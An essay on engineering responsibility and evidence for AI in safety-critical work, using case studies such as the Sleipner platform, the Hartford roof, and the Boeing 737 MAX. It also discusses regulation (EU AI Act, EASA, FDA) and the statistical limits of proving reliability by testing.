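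A short hand calculation would have exposed the error in the force. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), from an association for engineering simulation, uses the tricell wall as an exercise and recommends estimating its forces by hand. The supports at the two ends of the wall must together carry the whole push of the water, however stiff the wall is. If the load is even, each end carries half:

*V* = *pL*/2

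Here *V* is the shear force per metre of height, *p* is the net water pressure and *L* is the clear span of the wall. Under 65 metres of seawater, the pressure is about 0.65 meganewtons per square metre. If the span were 4 metres, the shear force at each end would be about 1.3 meganewtons per metre of height, but a program that underestimated it by 43 per cent would give about 0.74. An engineer who compared the two figures would see that the program had left out nearly half the force.

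The engineers did make manual checks, but they had several thousand locations to consider under several hundred combinations of load, so they used the software to identify the critical ones. Both errors made the ends of the tricell walls look safe, so the software did not flag them. The engineers' hand calculations were independent of the program, but they relied on it to choose where to calculate. An engineer who asks an AI system to list the forty most dangerous culverts, and then inspects only those forty, would likewise miss any dangerous culvert that the system wrongly left off the list.

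In October 1988 the engineering firm Dr. techn. Olav Olsen put the distorted blocks on the agenda, and Veritec, an outside reviewer, warned that long, narrow blocks could make the results less accurate. The design team asked two consultants to review the distorted blocks, and the consultants proposed corrections in several places. The team left the blocks in the tricells unchanged because their angles were off by only 13 and 26 degrees, and the program's handbook reported generally good results up to 45. The team would have learned more by comparing the calculated forces with the weight of the water. The engineers also discussed placing a minimum amount of reinforcement at every level, but rejected the idea, which would have added cost and weight.

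Wackers denies that the designers made an error. An engineering professor told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results could not be right. Wackers replies that this is obvious only to people who know which wall failed. At the time, each decision seemed sound to competent engineers and passed the formal reviews.

This is a good reason to be cautious about blaming the designers, but it does not show that a check would have been impractical. Engineers can routinely apply *V* = *pL*/2 to every type of wall without hindsight. The tricell corners of an earlier platform had also cracked in the 1970s, which was a reason to look there first. After the sinking, the engineers designed the entire replacement with methods from before the computer era, and had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner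 Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, called for more emphasis on basic structural mechanics in teaching and better coordination between preliminary design and computer analysis.

The Sleipner failure is also evidence against relying on past success. Norwegian Contractors had delivered eleven platforms of this type, and its engineers chose the analysis program partly because they had used it in ten large studies.

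### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. The roof was a space frame, a deep three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and its engineers had relied on computer analysis to design it.

A slender bar under compression tends to fail by buckling, or bowing out sideways. The load at which this happens is roughly

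*P* = π²*EI*/*L*²

where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and *L* is the distance between the points that hold it in place. The designers assumed that braces held the bars in the top layer every 15 feet. As Martin and Delatte recount in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (2001), the bars around the edge had braces only every 30 feet, and those in the interior had inadequate bracing at their midpoints. Doubling *L* cuts the buckling load to a quarter.

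Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city, calculated that some of the edge bars were overloaded by 852 per cent, others by 213 per cent, and some interior bars by 72 per cent. The spacing of the braces alone cannot explain the largest figure. The designers had also underestimated the weight of the roof and chosen a cross-shaped bar that was weak for its purpose. Other investigators disagreed about what failed first, and one blamed a faulty weld.

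An engineer with the drawings could have checked the bracing without knowing anything about the program. She would have picked a bar at the edge, read off the distance between its braces and put that distance into the formula.

The roof itself also showed warning signs. When contractors raised the frame in 1973, it sagged about twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted. Either it was carrying about twice the expected load or it was about half as stiff as the designers believed, and either was a reason to redo the analysis. The engineers replied that some discrepancy was to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the frame had bent too much for the panels along its edge to fit, and altered the panels' supports.

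The Hartford engineers thus had an independent check and trusted the computer over it. Experiments on automation bias have examined this tendency. In both failures, a simple check could have exposed a very large error without any study of the software. Two failures cannot show how often checks succeed, because hardly anyone publishes an account of a beam that an engineer corrected before construction. The case for such checks is probably stronger with opaque AI, because an engineer may have only the output to examine. At Sleipner and Hartford, a suspicious engineer could also have examined the computer model and found the distorted blocks or the missing braces.

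### When there is too much to check

The chief engineer in Case 86-2 had more designs than he could review, and AI will put many more engineers in his position. An engineer who spent one minute on each of the forty thousand culvert photographs would need about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, and the firm bought the program to avoid that work.

She could check a random sample of 400 instead. Suppose the program is wrong about one photograph in every 500, so that it makes about 80 mistakes in the whole set. The chance that her sample contains none of them is

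(1 − 1/500)^400 ≈ 0.45

She would therefore have an almost even chance of finding nothing wrong. Sampling is a good way to discover that a program is poor, but she still depends on the program's record for the 39,600 photographs she did not see. For those, she needs the kind of evidence that supporters of proven reliability ask for.

Supporters of checking can reply that many checks each cover a large part of the work. If an AI system designs a building with 3,000 members, an engineer needs only a few minutes to compare the total load on the foundations with the building's total weight. She can also concentrate on members whose failure would bring down others, but she must choose them from her own understanding of the structure, or she will repeat the mistake made at Sleipner. These methods work best where the laws of mechanics constrain the answer, and she has no similar calculation for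 checking whether a program has missed a crack in a photograph.

Some AI outputs are difficult to check even one at a time. An engineer can confirm fairly quickly that a layout is strong enough, but checking fifty thousand lines of AI-written control software might take longer than writing them. A firm could ask the AI for smaller pieces that a person can test separately, or accept that it will save less time than it had hoped. If it does neither, the public will take the engineer's seal to mean that someone has checked the software when nobody really has.

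### Engineers who could not have done the work

Checking requires knowledge of the subject. In *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's licensing board, Evans (2026) warns engineers that they cannot use AI to expand their competence. This would rule out the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM. It helps less when competent engineers gradually stop practising the skills they would need to catch an AI system's mistakes.

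The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) is based partly on interviews with 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, insurers and licensing officials. It concludes that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgment, and that firms must rethink training and mentoring. The institute chose its participants for their experience and does not claim that they represent the whole profession. Their concern is still plausible, because young engineers learn what a reasonable answer looks like partly by doing routine calculations, which are among the first tasks a firm would give to AI. The builders of Sleipner could return to slide-rule methods because these were only about twenty years old, but a firm whose engineers had never sized a wall by hand would have no earlier methods to return to.

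One remedy is to keep doing some of the work by hand. Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers always make simple calculations, both to check the computer and to improve their own understanding. A firm could ask a junior engineer to estimate the size of each main beam before seeing the AI's answer. She would get practice, and the AI's figure could not influence her estimate. The exercise would take up some of the time AI saves, so the firm might be tempted to drop it when a deadline approached.

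Checking a layout can also require less skill than finding it, provided the engineer has a trusted method for judging the answer. Nobody has such a method for predictions of when a particular buried pipe will burst. An engineer can reject an absurd prediction, but if the program gives one pipe a 3 per cent chance of bursting this year and another 5 per cent, her professional judgment gives her little basis for correcting those figures. In that case an accountable engineer adds less protection than a well-tested program does, and her most useful contribution may be to insist that the program is tested.

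### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a more fundamental objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little real control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

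One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. Early accounts of both accidents put much of the blame on the operators and pilots.

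An engineer who must approve AI designs could end up in a similar position. Suppose her employer introduces a design tool and expects her to seal forty layouts a week. In a 40-hour week, she has an hour for each, even if a proper review takes four. If one of the structures fails, the licensing board will look for the name on the seal, while the manager who set the quota and the company that sold the tool may face no professional discipline. Every group the ACEC Research Institute interviewed, including the technology vendors, agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work. Elish's argument is a reason to be wary of that agreement, since vendors benefit from a rule that places responsibility on their customers.

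Legal liability does not always fall on those in control either. Wackers writes that after Sleipner sank, lawyers pursued the main contractor and exempted its subcontractors, and that only the contractor's owner could have paid so large a sum. Liability is less settled when engineers use AI. Naser (2025) argues that engineers are unsure which legal and regulatory frameworks govern their decisions when they use machine learning.

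Supporters of the accountable engineer reasonably reply that responsible charge is supposed to prevent this situation. North Carolina requires the engineer to have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress. In Case 20-2, the NSPE board told an engineer without control over the design to withhold his seal. Engineers also usually have days or weeks to decide, while the crew of Flight 447 had minutes. On this reading, the engineer with forty layouts should seal the ten she has time to review and refuse the other thirty.

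That reply is correct about the rules, but an employee who refuses thirty layouts a week may lose her job. Her legal authority to refuse protects the public only if she can risk using it. Firms could help by setting a minimum time for each review and letting a second engineer settle disputes, and regulators that license firms could discipline a firm whose quotas made proper checks impossible. Clients could also ask for the hours spent on checking. Those who decide how much time the engineer gets would then bear some of the consequences of a bad check.

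Requiring an accountable engineer to check the work would not help much with AI that acts on its own. A town could make its engineer responsible for the footbridge monitor, and she could inspect the bridge whenever an alarm sounded. But if the monitor missed a serious crack, she would have no output to check and no chance to intervene. The people who could have prevented the failure are those who designed the monitor, tested it and approved its use.

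## The view that makers, certifiers and regulators must hold the understanding

People who use an aircraft, vehicle or medical device that contains AI usually have neither the access nor the time to study the AI. A nurse, for example, cannot examine the training data behind a heart monitor during a shift. Some engineers and regulators therefore hold that people who are able to study the system must understand it before the product goes into service. The maker must know how the system works and where it fails, and a certifier or regulator must confirm this independently. Everyone else should get the information their own task requires. Supporters of this view can accept that most users will never understand the system, provided that someone with the power to stop its release understood it.

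### Different people need different explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has set out in some detail who needs to know what. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. Under this definition, whether a system is explainable depends partly on who is asking and how soon they need the answer, whereas NIST's definition concerns only the system's mechanisms.

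EASA identifies four groups who need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it, and those who later analyse what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. Suppose an aircraft uses AI to find the runway in camera images during landing. Its developers need to know which features of the image affect the result, so that they can discover errors such as mistaking a wet taxiway for a runway. The certifier needs to see how the developers looked for such errors and what they found. After an accident, an investigator needs a record of the images and outputs. All three want a very detailed view of how the system works internally. The pilot, who may have less than a minute, needs to know whether the system has found the runway, how certain the result is, and when to ignore it.

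But the maker often decides what each group needs to know, and it may have commercial reasons to tell pilots and regulators less.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to write them since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case lets a regulator see what the maker believes about the system and why, so the regulator can look for flaws in the argument.

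Suppose the maker of the footbridge monitor adds a simple gauge that sounds an alarm when the deck sags beyond a fixed limit. Each year, about one bridge in a thousand develops dangerous damage. The town will accept a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year that a bridge has dangerous damage and neither device detects it. A much shortened safety case might run as follows:

- Claim: on steel footbridges with spans of 15 to 40 metres, the monitor and the gauge together meet the town's target.
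- Argument: the monitor misses 5 per cent of dangerous damage and the gauge misses 10 per cent. Because they work in different ways, one device's misses are unrelated to the other's.
- Evidence: trials of both devices on bridges with known damage, wiring diagrams showing that they share no parts, and a list of conditions, such as new paving, in which the monitor is unreliable.

If the argument is right, the yearly chance of undetected damage on a given bridge is

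0.001 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000005

or 1 in 200,000, which is twice as good as the target. But a reviewer who understands bridges would question the argument. The monitor measures frequency and the gauge measures sag, and both change mainly when the bridge loses stiffness. A crack in one important weld can be dangerous while barely affecting the stiffness of the whole bridge, so both devices may miss it. If such cracks make up 4 per cent of dangerous damage, the chance is at least

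0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004

or 1 in 25,000, four times worse than the town will accept.

The individual figures of 5 and 10 per cent could still be correct, and testing each device separately would not reveal the fault, which is in the assumption that connects them. The reviewer found it because the maker had written the assumption down and she knew what the monitor responds to. She did not need to follow every calculation in the model. This is good evidence for the view that somebody must understand a safety-related system, and that this person need not be the user.

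A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because of a widespread assumption that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. A maker who starts from the conclusion that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that supports it. The reviewer must therefore be independent and must try to show that the claim is false.

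### Three sets of rules

The EU's AI Act divides information about a high-risk system between its maker, the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design such systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health and safety. A town that received such instructions with its bridge monitor should learn from them that new paving can cause a false alarm.

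The Act requires makers to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". In NIST's terms, it requires every high-risk system to be interpretable, because the deployer must be able to tell what an output means, but it does not require every system to be explainable. A maker could therefore sell an opaque model for a high-risk use if the instructions were good enough and the system met the Act's other requirements.

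Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limitations, resist automation bias, and override or stop the system. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to the Act that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and support them. The maker must also prepare technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, so the authorities can learn more about a system than the deployer does.

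The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Annex III includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A system that controls the pressure in a town's water mains would probably qualify, but a footbridge monitor may not, even though people could die if it failed.

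Aviation has its own rules, and EASA is adapting them to the AI Act. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to what EASA (2026) calls advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

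EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system but does not automatically rule out opaque ones. It accepts in the 2024 paper that engineers may not always be able to open the "black box" and may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. As one precaution, it keeps AI away from the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade software and hardware from A to E by how severe the consequences of failure would be. EASA said it would initially accept no machine learning at levels A and B, and would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. It also limited its guidance to models that stop learning before approval. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the 2025 proposal keeps both kinds of limit.

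In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, and wants their inputs, processing and decisions to be open to scrutiny. In the case of the runway camera, EASA might approve an opaque network for a less critical task if conventional software guarded against its mistakes, but the pilots' association would want someone to be able to trace how the network found the runway.

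The amount of evidence regulators require should depend on how much people rely on the system. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output, but a tool whose output people use unchecked should meet a standard that matches the risk. It also suggested that authorities ask what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which parts of the evidence they can review themselves. A regulator that lacks the staff to examine a neural network would have to pay for an independent assessment or accept the maker's claims.

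The rules for medical devices cover disclosure to the widest audience. In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. According to the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, relevant information should go to patients and carers as well as to the doctors who use a device and the administrators who choose it. Under the principles, makers should disclose a device's known biases and ways of failing, and identify any groups of patients poorly represented in the training data or clinical studies.

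The three regulators also address when and where people should receive the information. A warning deep in a manual may not help a doctor who is reading a scan, so the regulators suggest on-screen warnings at risky steps in the work or when the input has certain features. For example, a heart monitor trained only on data from adults could display a warning whenever a nurse entered a child's age. Under the principles, makers should explain how the model reaches an output when this information "is available and easily understood". If nobody can explain the model, makers should still provide the other information the regulators recommend.

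| Rules | Who should get information | Must the maker explain how an output arose? | Force in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use high-risk systems, and the people who oversee them | Only where applicable | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA guidance and proposal | Developers, certifiers, operational staff, maintenance staff and investigators | Yes, as far as each group needs; other safeguards may cover what stays opaque | Guidance and a proposal |
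| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles | Clinicians, patients, carers and those who make decisions about devices | When the information is available and easy to understand | Voluntary |

None of the three requires the user to fully understand a model's reasoning. They put more weight on the system's purpose, limits and performance. This is sensible for a nurse or pilot, who must decide whether to act on an output and can rarely investigate it. It also makes users depend heavily on the maker to know those limits and report them honestly.

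### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the maker does neither. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was conventional software, not machine learning.

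The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on only one at a time, so a false reading from that one could set it off. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this happened on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain wrote in the maintenance log which warnings he had seen, but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day a different crew fought the system more than 20 times before they lost control.

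Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, according to ASIS International's summary of the committee's findings. It also did not disclose that a warning light meant to come on when the two sensors disagreed was not working on about 80 per cent of the fleet. The FAA had certified the light as standard equipment.

Boeing also withheld a simulator test result from the FAA. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee called Boeing's failure to share the result "inconceivable and inexcusable", while accepting that no rule required Boeing to share it.

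That figure affected how dangerous MCAS appeared to be. A false activation is a nuisance if pilots respond in four seconds, but it may destroy the aircraft if they take ten. EASA's limits on AI also depend on how severe a failure would be, which depends on similar assumptions about what the crew will do. A maker who assumed that pilots always respond quickly could give an AI system too low a criticality grade. To enforce such limits, a regulator needs to see the simulator results.

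The committee concluded that the crashes followed from mistaken assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also blamed production pressure and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. It found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but Indonesia's accident investigators had already listed the reliance on one sensor and the lack of guidance about MCAS among the contributing factors in 2019. They also listed failures outside Boeing, such as the faulty calibration of the replacement sensor.

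Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months.

A rule that safety-related software must be explainable would not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was already explainable. It lacked transparency in NIST's sense, since the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. The pilots needed to know that a system could move the tail without their command, what that would look like, and which switches would stop it, but they did not need to read the code. The third pilot on the earlier flight worked out the remedy without having been told about MCAS, so an explanation was not strictly necessary, but relying on every crew to do the same would have been reckless. A captain who knew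 about MCAS might also have realised what the next crew had to be told.

The case supports the principle that each party should get the information its task needs, but it is also the most serious evidence against trusting makers and regulators to ensure this. Boeing stood to lose money if airlines had to give pilots extra training, and the FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. Supporters can reply that both broke the principle, and that the remedy is to enforce it with mandatory disclosure, independent reviewers and protection for employees who report problems. This reply seems right but incomplete, because anyone who proposes to leave the understanding of AI to its makers and certifiers still has to explain why they would act better than Boeing and the FAA did.

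### When the makers do not understand it either

An FAA engineer who read a full description of MCAS could have seen that it depended on one sensor. A neural network has no equivalent statement of what its output depends on for its makers or anyone else to read. The problem is worse when several companies are involved. Suppose a supplier builds a cockpit assistant on another company's LLM. The LLM's developer knows little about flying, and the supplier doesn't know what was in the training data. Each may assume that the other has considered how the model behaves when an engine fails.

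Supporters of this view have to say what makers must understand. A practical standard is that makers understand the system well enough to support a safety case. They would need to know the conditions it was designed for, how it behaves near the edge of those conditions, and what will limit the harm when it is wrong. Requiring them to understand the reasoning behind each output would be less practical, because no LLM would meet that standard.

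Engineers can sometimes limit the harm with a simple component that they understand. If an AI system plans an aircraft's descent, conventional software can reject any path that passes too close to the ground. The safety case then rests largely on the conventional software, and it matters less that nobody can explain the plan. This works where an engineer can write down in advance what would be unsafe, but not for an AI system that detects pedestrians, because a program that could reliably detect when the system had missed someone would itself be a better pedestrian detector. A second sensor such as radar can help, but the makers have to show that both will seldom miss the same person, which is the step that failed for the footbridge.

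Makers understand such systems only up to a point, so the case for safety depends mostly on testing. This view is then close to the view that puts proven reliability first, except that an outside body decides whether the proof is good enough.

### Licensing the people who build AI

NSPE would make individuals answerable. In its position statement, it says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE argues that a licence ensures that engineers are qualified, experienced and accountable. Under these standards, an engineer who signed off a flight-control system she did not understand could lose her right to practise, as she could for sealing plans for a bridge she had not checked.

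The society has revised the statement since adopting it. The September 2023 text said AI systems should be "transparent and accountable" (NSPE, 2023), and the current version says "transparent, explainable, and accountable". The 2023 text already supported helping users "to understand how decisions are made", so the change is smaller than it looks. NSPE does not define "explainable" or specify how much users should understand, so the new word does not settle whether an engineer may approve an opaque model. The current version also covers those who deploy AI, whereas the 2023 text covered those who design, develop or oversee it. This addition may matter more in practice, since those who deploy AI could include an employee of a water utility who installs a system that someone else built.

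Critics can object that there are too few licensed engineers to do the work. Few software developers in the United States have ever sought a licence. In 2018 NCEES announced it would drop its licensing exam in software engineering, which only 81 candidates had taken in five sittings. If every developer of safety-related AI had to hold a licence, companies would have to stop most of their work or move it abroad.

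The best reply is that one licensed person could take responsible charge of a project without everyone else on it needing a licence, just as one engineer seals a building that dozens of people helped to design. NSPE once suggested something similar in comments to NIST on its framework for managing AI risk, calling for a licensed engineer or a "duly certified" individual with the authority to approve or reject an AI project's methods. That is more workable than the position statement, which, as written, applies to everyone who designs or develops such a system.

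A second objection is that a licence would not show competence in AI. An engineer can pass an exam on soil mechanics and know nothing about neural networks. In 1999 the ACM opposed licensing software engineers, saying it was premature and would do little for the quality and reliability of software. Machine learning changes faster than most branches of engineering, so an exam might test methods that companies have already abandoned.

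Supporters can answer that a soil specialist who approved a pedestrian detector would already be breaking the rule on competence, and that a new exam could cover things that change slowly, such as how to design a test, build a safety case or find causes that make two safeguards fail together. But in giving this answer they concede that the present exams are not enough. Until a suitable exam exists, a licence would show mainly that its holder has accepted a duty to the public and can be punished for breaching it. That has some value, since an engineer who may lose her licence has a reason to resist a manager who wants to hide a bad test result.

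The states' licensing exemptions for manufacturers are a harder obstacle to remove. The usual justification is that the company is responsible for its products and federal agencies regulate the most dangerous ones. The exemptions cover much of the work that most concerns NSPE, including work on aircraft, cars and medical devices. Each state legislature would have to narrow its own exemption, and manufacturers would probably resist. State licences are also poorly suited to a model that one team trains in California, another tests in Germany and a carmaker sells worldwide.

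Supporters of licensure think the exemptions also need to change. After the 737 MAX crashes, it is hard to argue that a company's liability and a federal certificate always protect the public well enough. Canada offers a possible model. Engineers Canada would treat software as engineering work when people could reasonably expect its failure to harm life, health, property or the environment, whoever employs the author. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering Technology in Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* applies this test to self-driving vehicles and asks the federal government to require engineers to be involved in the programmes it funds. It points out that vehicles designed abroad may cope badly with Canadian winters, which a locally licensed engineer would have reason to check.

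A licence would not give an engineer more time, better data or a sympathetic employer, and without those she could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures she had little control over. Licensing would do more if the engineer had to sign the safety case and the regulator could read it. She would then answer for a specific argument that outsiders could test, and her employer would find it harder to overrule her without leaving a record.

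## How far testing alone can show that a system is safe

The four views disagree over three questions of fact: what testing can prove, whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes, and whether those explanations accurately describe the system. The first question matters most to supporters of proven reliability, because engineers have less reason to look inside an opaque model if tests can establish that it almost never fails.

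### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. It may still fail sometimes, because a system with a low failure rate *p* will often pass every test. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set that chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

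*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. The 95 per cent means that a system with a worse failure rate would pass all of these tests less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure in *n* tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would need about 4,700 tests with no other failure to show a rate below one in a thousand.

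An occasion counts as a test only if the system could have failed. The maker of the footbridge monitor might truthfully report that 200 monitors ran for a year without missing any dangerous damage. But if one bridge in a thousand develops such damage each year, there is only an 18 per cent chance that any of the 200 did, so the monitors were probably never tested on it. To show that the monitor misses less than 5 per cent of dangerous damage, the maker would need to try it on 59 dangerously damaged bridges without a miss. At the same rate of damage, it would take about 59 years for that many cases to arise among a thousand bridges. In practice the maker would have to damage old bridges on purpose or simulate the damage, and argue that real damage produces the same sensor readings.

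Past success is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to assume. The reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini considered an engineer who begins with no idea how reliable a program is and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the program has run for *t* hours without failing, she should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours at

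∫₀^∞ *t*e^(−λ*t*) · e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/2

The prediction combines what the assessor now believes about the program's failure rate, λ, with the chance that a program with that rate runs another *t* hours without failing. After a year without failure, she can therefore expect only an even chance of a second such year. She can justify a higher probability only if she has some other reason to think the program reliable.

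### Cars and flight software

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers then had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

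Even a self-driving car that was safer than human drivers would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. If its fatality rate were 20 per cent lower than theirs, it would pass only about one time in eleven. To show that it was safer, testers would need about 13 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 144 deaths and the car about 115. With fewer deaths, chance could easily hide the difference. Kalra and Paddock estimated that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

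Aviation authorities generally want flight software failures that could destroy an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that by testing, engineers would need to run the software for about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand computers roughly 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA, also concluded that testing on this scale is impractical in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

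Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. They found that the first, reliability growth modelling, still requires too much. It predicts future failures from the rate at which testers find and correct faults. The second is to have separate teams write the same program, so that another version can still work if one fails. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 10,000 flights. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. If one failure in a hundred affects both versions, because both teams misread the same instruction, both will fail once in a million flights. Engineers would need millions of test flights to tell these two rates apart, so experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence, which is also where the safety case for the footbridge failed.

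This arithmetic applies to conventional software as much as to neural networks. But the makers of conventional flight software can also trace each line of code to a written requirement, and certifiers give that evidence a lot of weight. The makers of a neural network have no equivalent, so they must rely more on tests, which cannot supply the missing evidence. This is a problem only for systems that must hardly ever fail. For many other tools, running three thousand tests is practical, and an error rate of one in a thousand may be good enough if an engineer checks the output anyway.

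### When use differs from the tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in the tests. With the thick foundation slab, the mismatch was easy to see, but it is often harder to notice.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A network could identify almost perfectly which institution an image came from, partly from details such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no other information, would have given an AUC of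 0.86.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar fault in 2021 in networks meant to detect COVID-19. Developers had often taken the images of infected patients from one group of hospitals and the rest from another, and the networks relied partly on text markers and patient positioning. The networks did very well on images from the same sources and much worse on images from new hospitals. The drop in performance revealed a problem, and the researchers used after-the-fact explanations to identify it.

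Newer work suggests that the problem persists. In 2024, researchers at Dartmouth used more than 25,000 knee X-rays to train two networks, one to predict whether patients avoided beer and the other whether they avoided refried beans. Both did better than chance, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. A knee X-ray doesn't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks must have used other clues, such as which clinic took the image.

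Large language models can also respond to details that should not matter. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort written reports of crashes involving self-driving vehicles. One task was to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Jang tested the model by editing 50 of the reports in ways that had a known correct effect on its rating. Adding an injury, a deployed airbag or another listed reason for calling the police correctly raised the rating in 94 to 100 per cent of cases. But edits that should have made no difference changed the rating in about 18 per cent of cases, and renaming the company that ran the vehicle changed it in 14 per cent.

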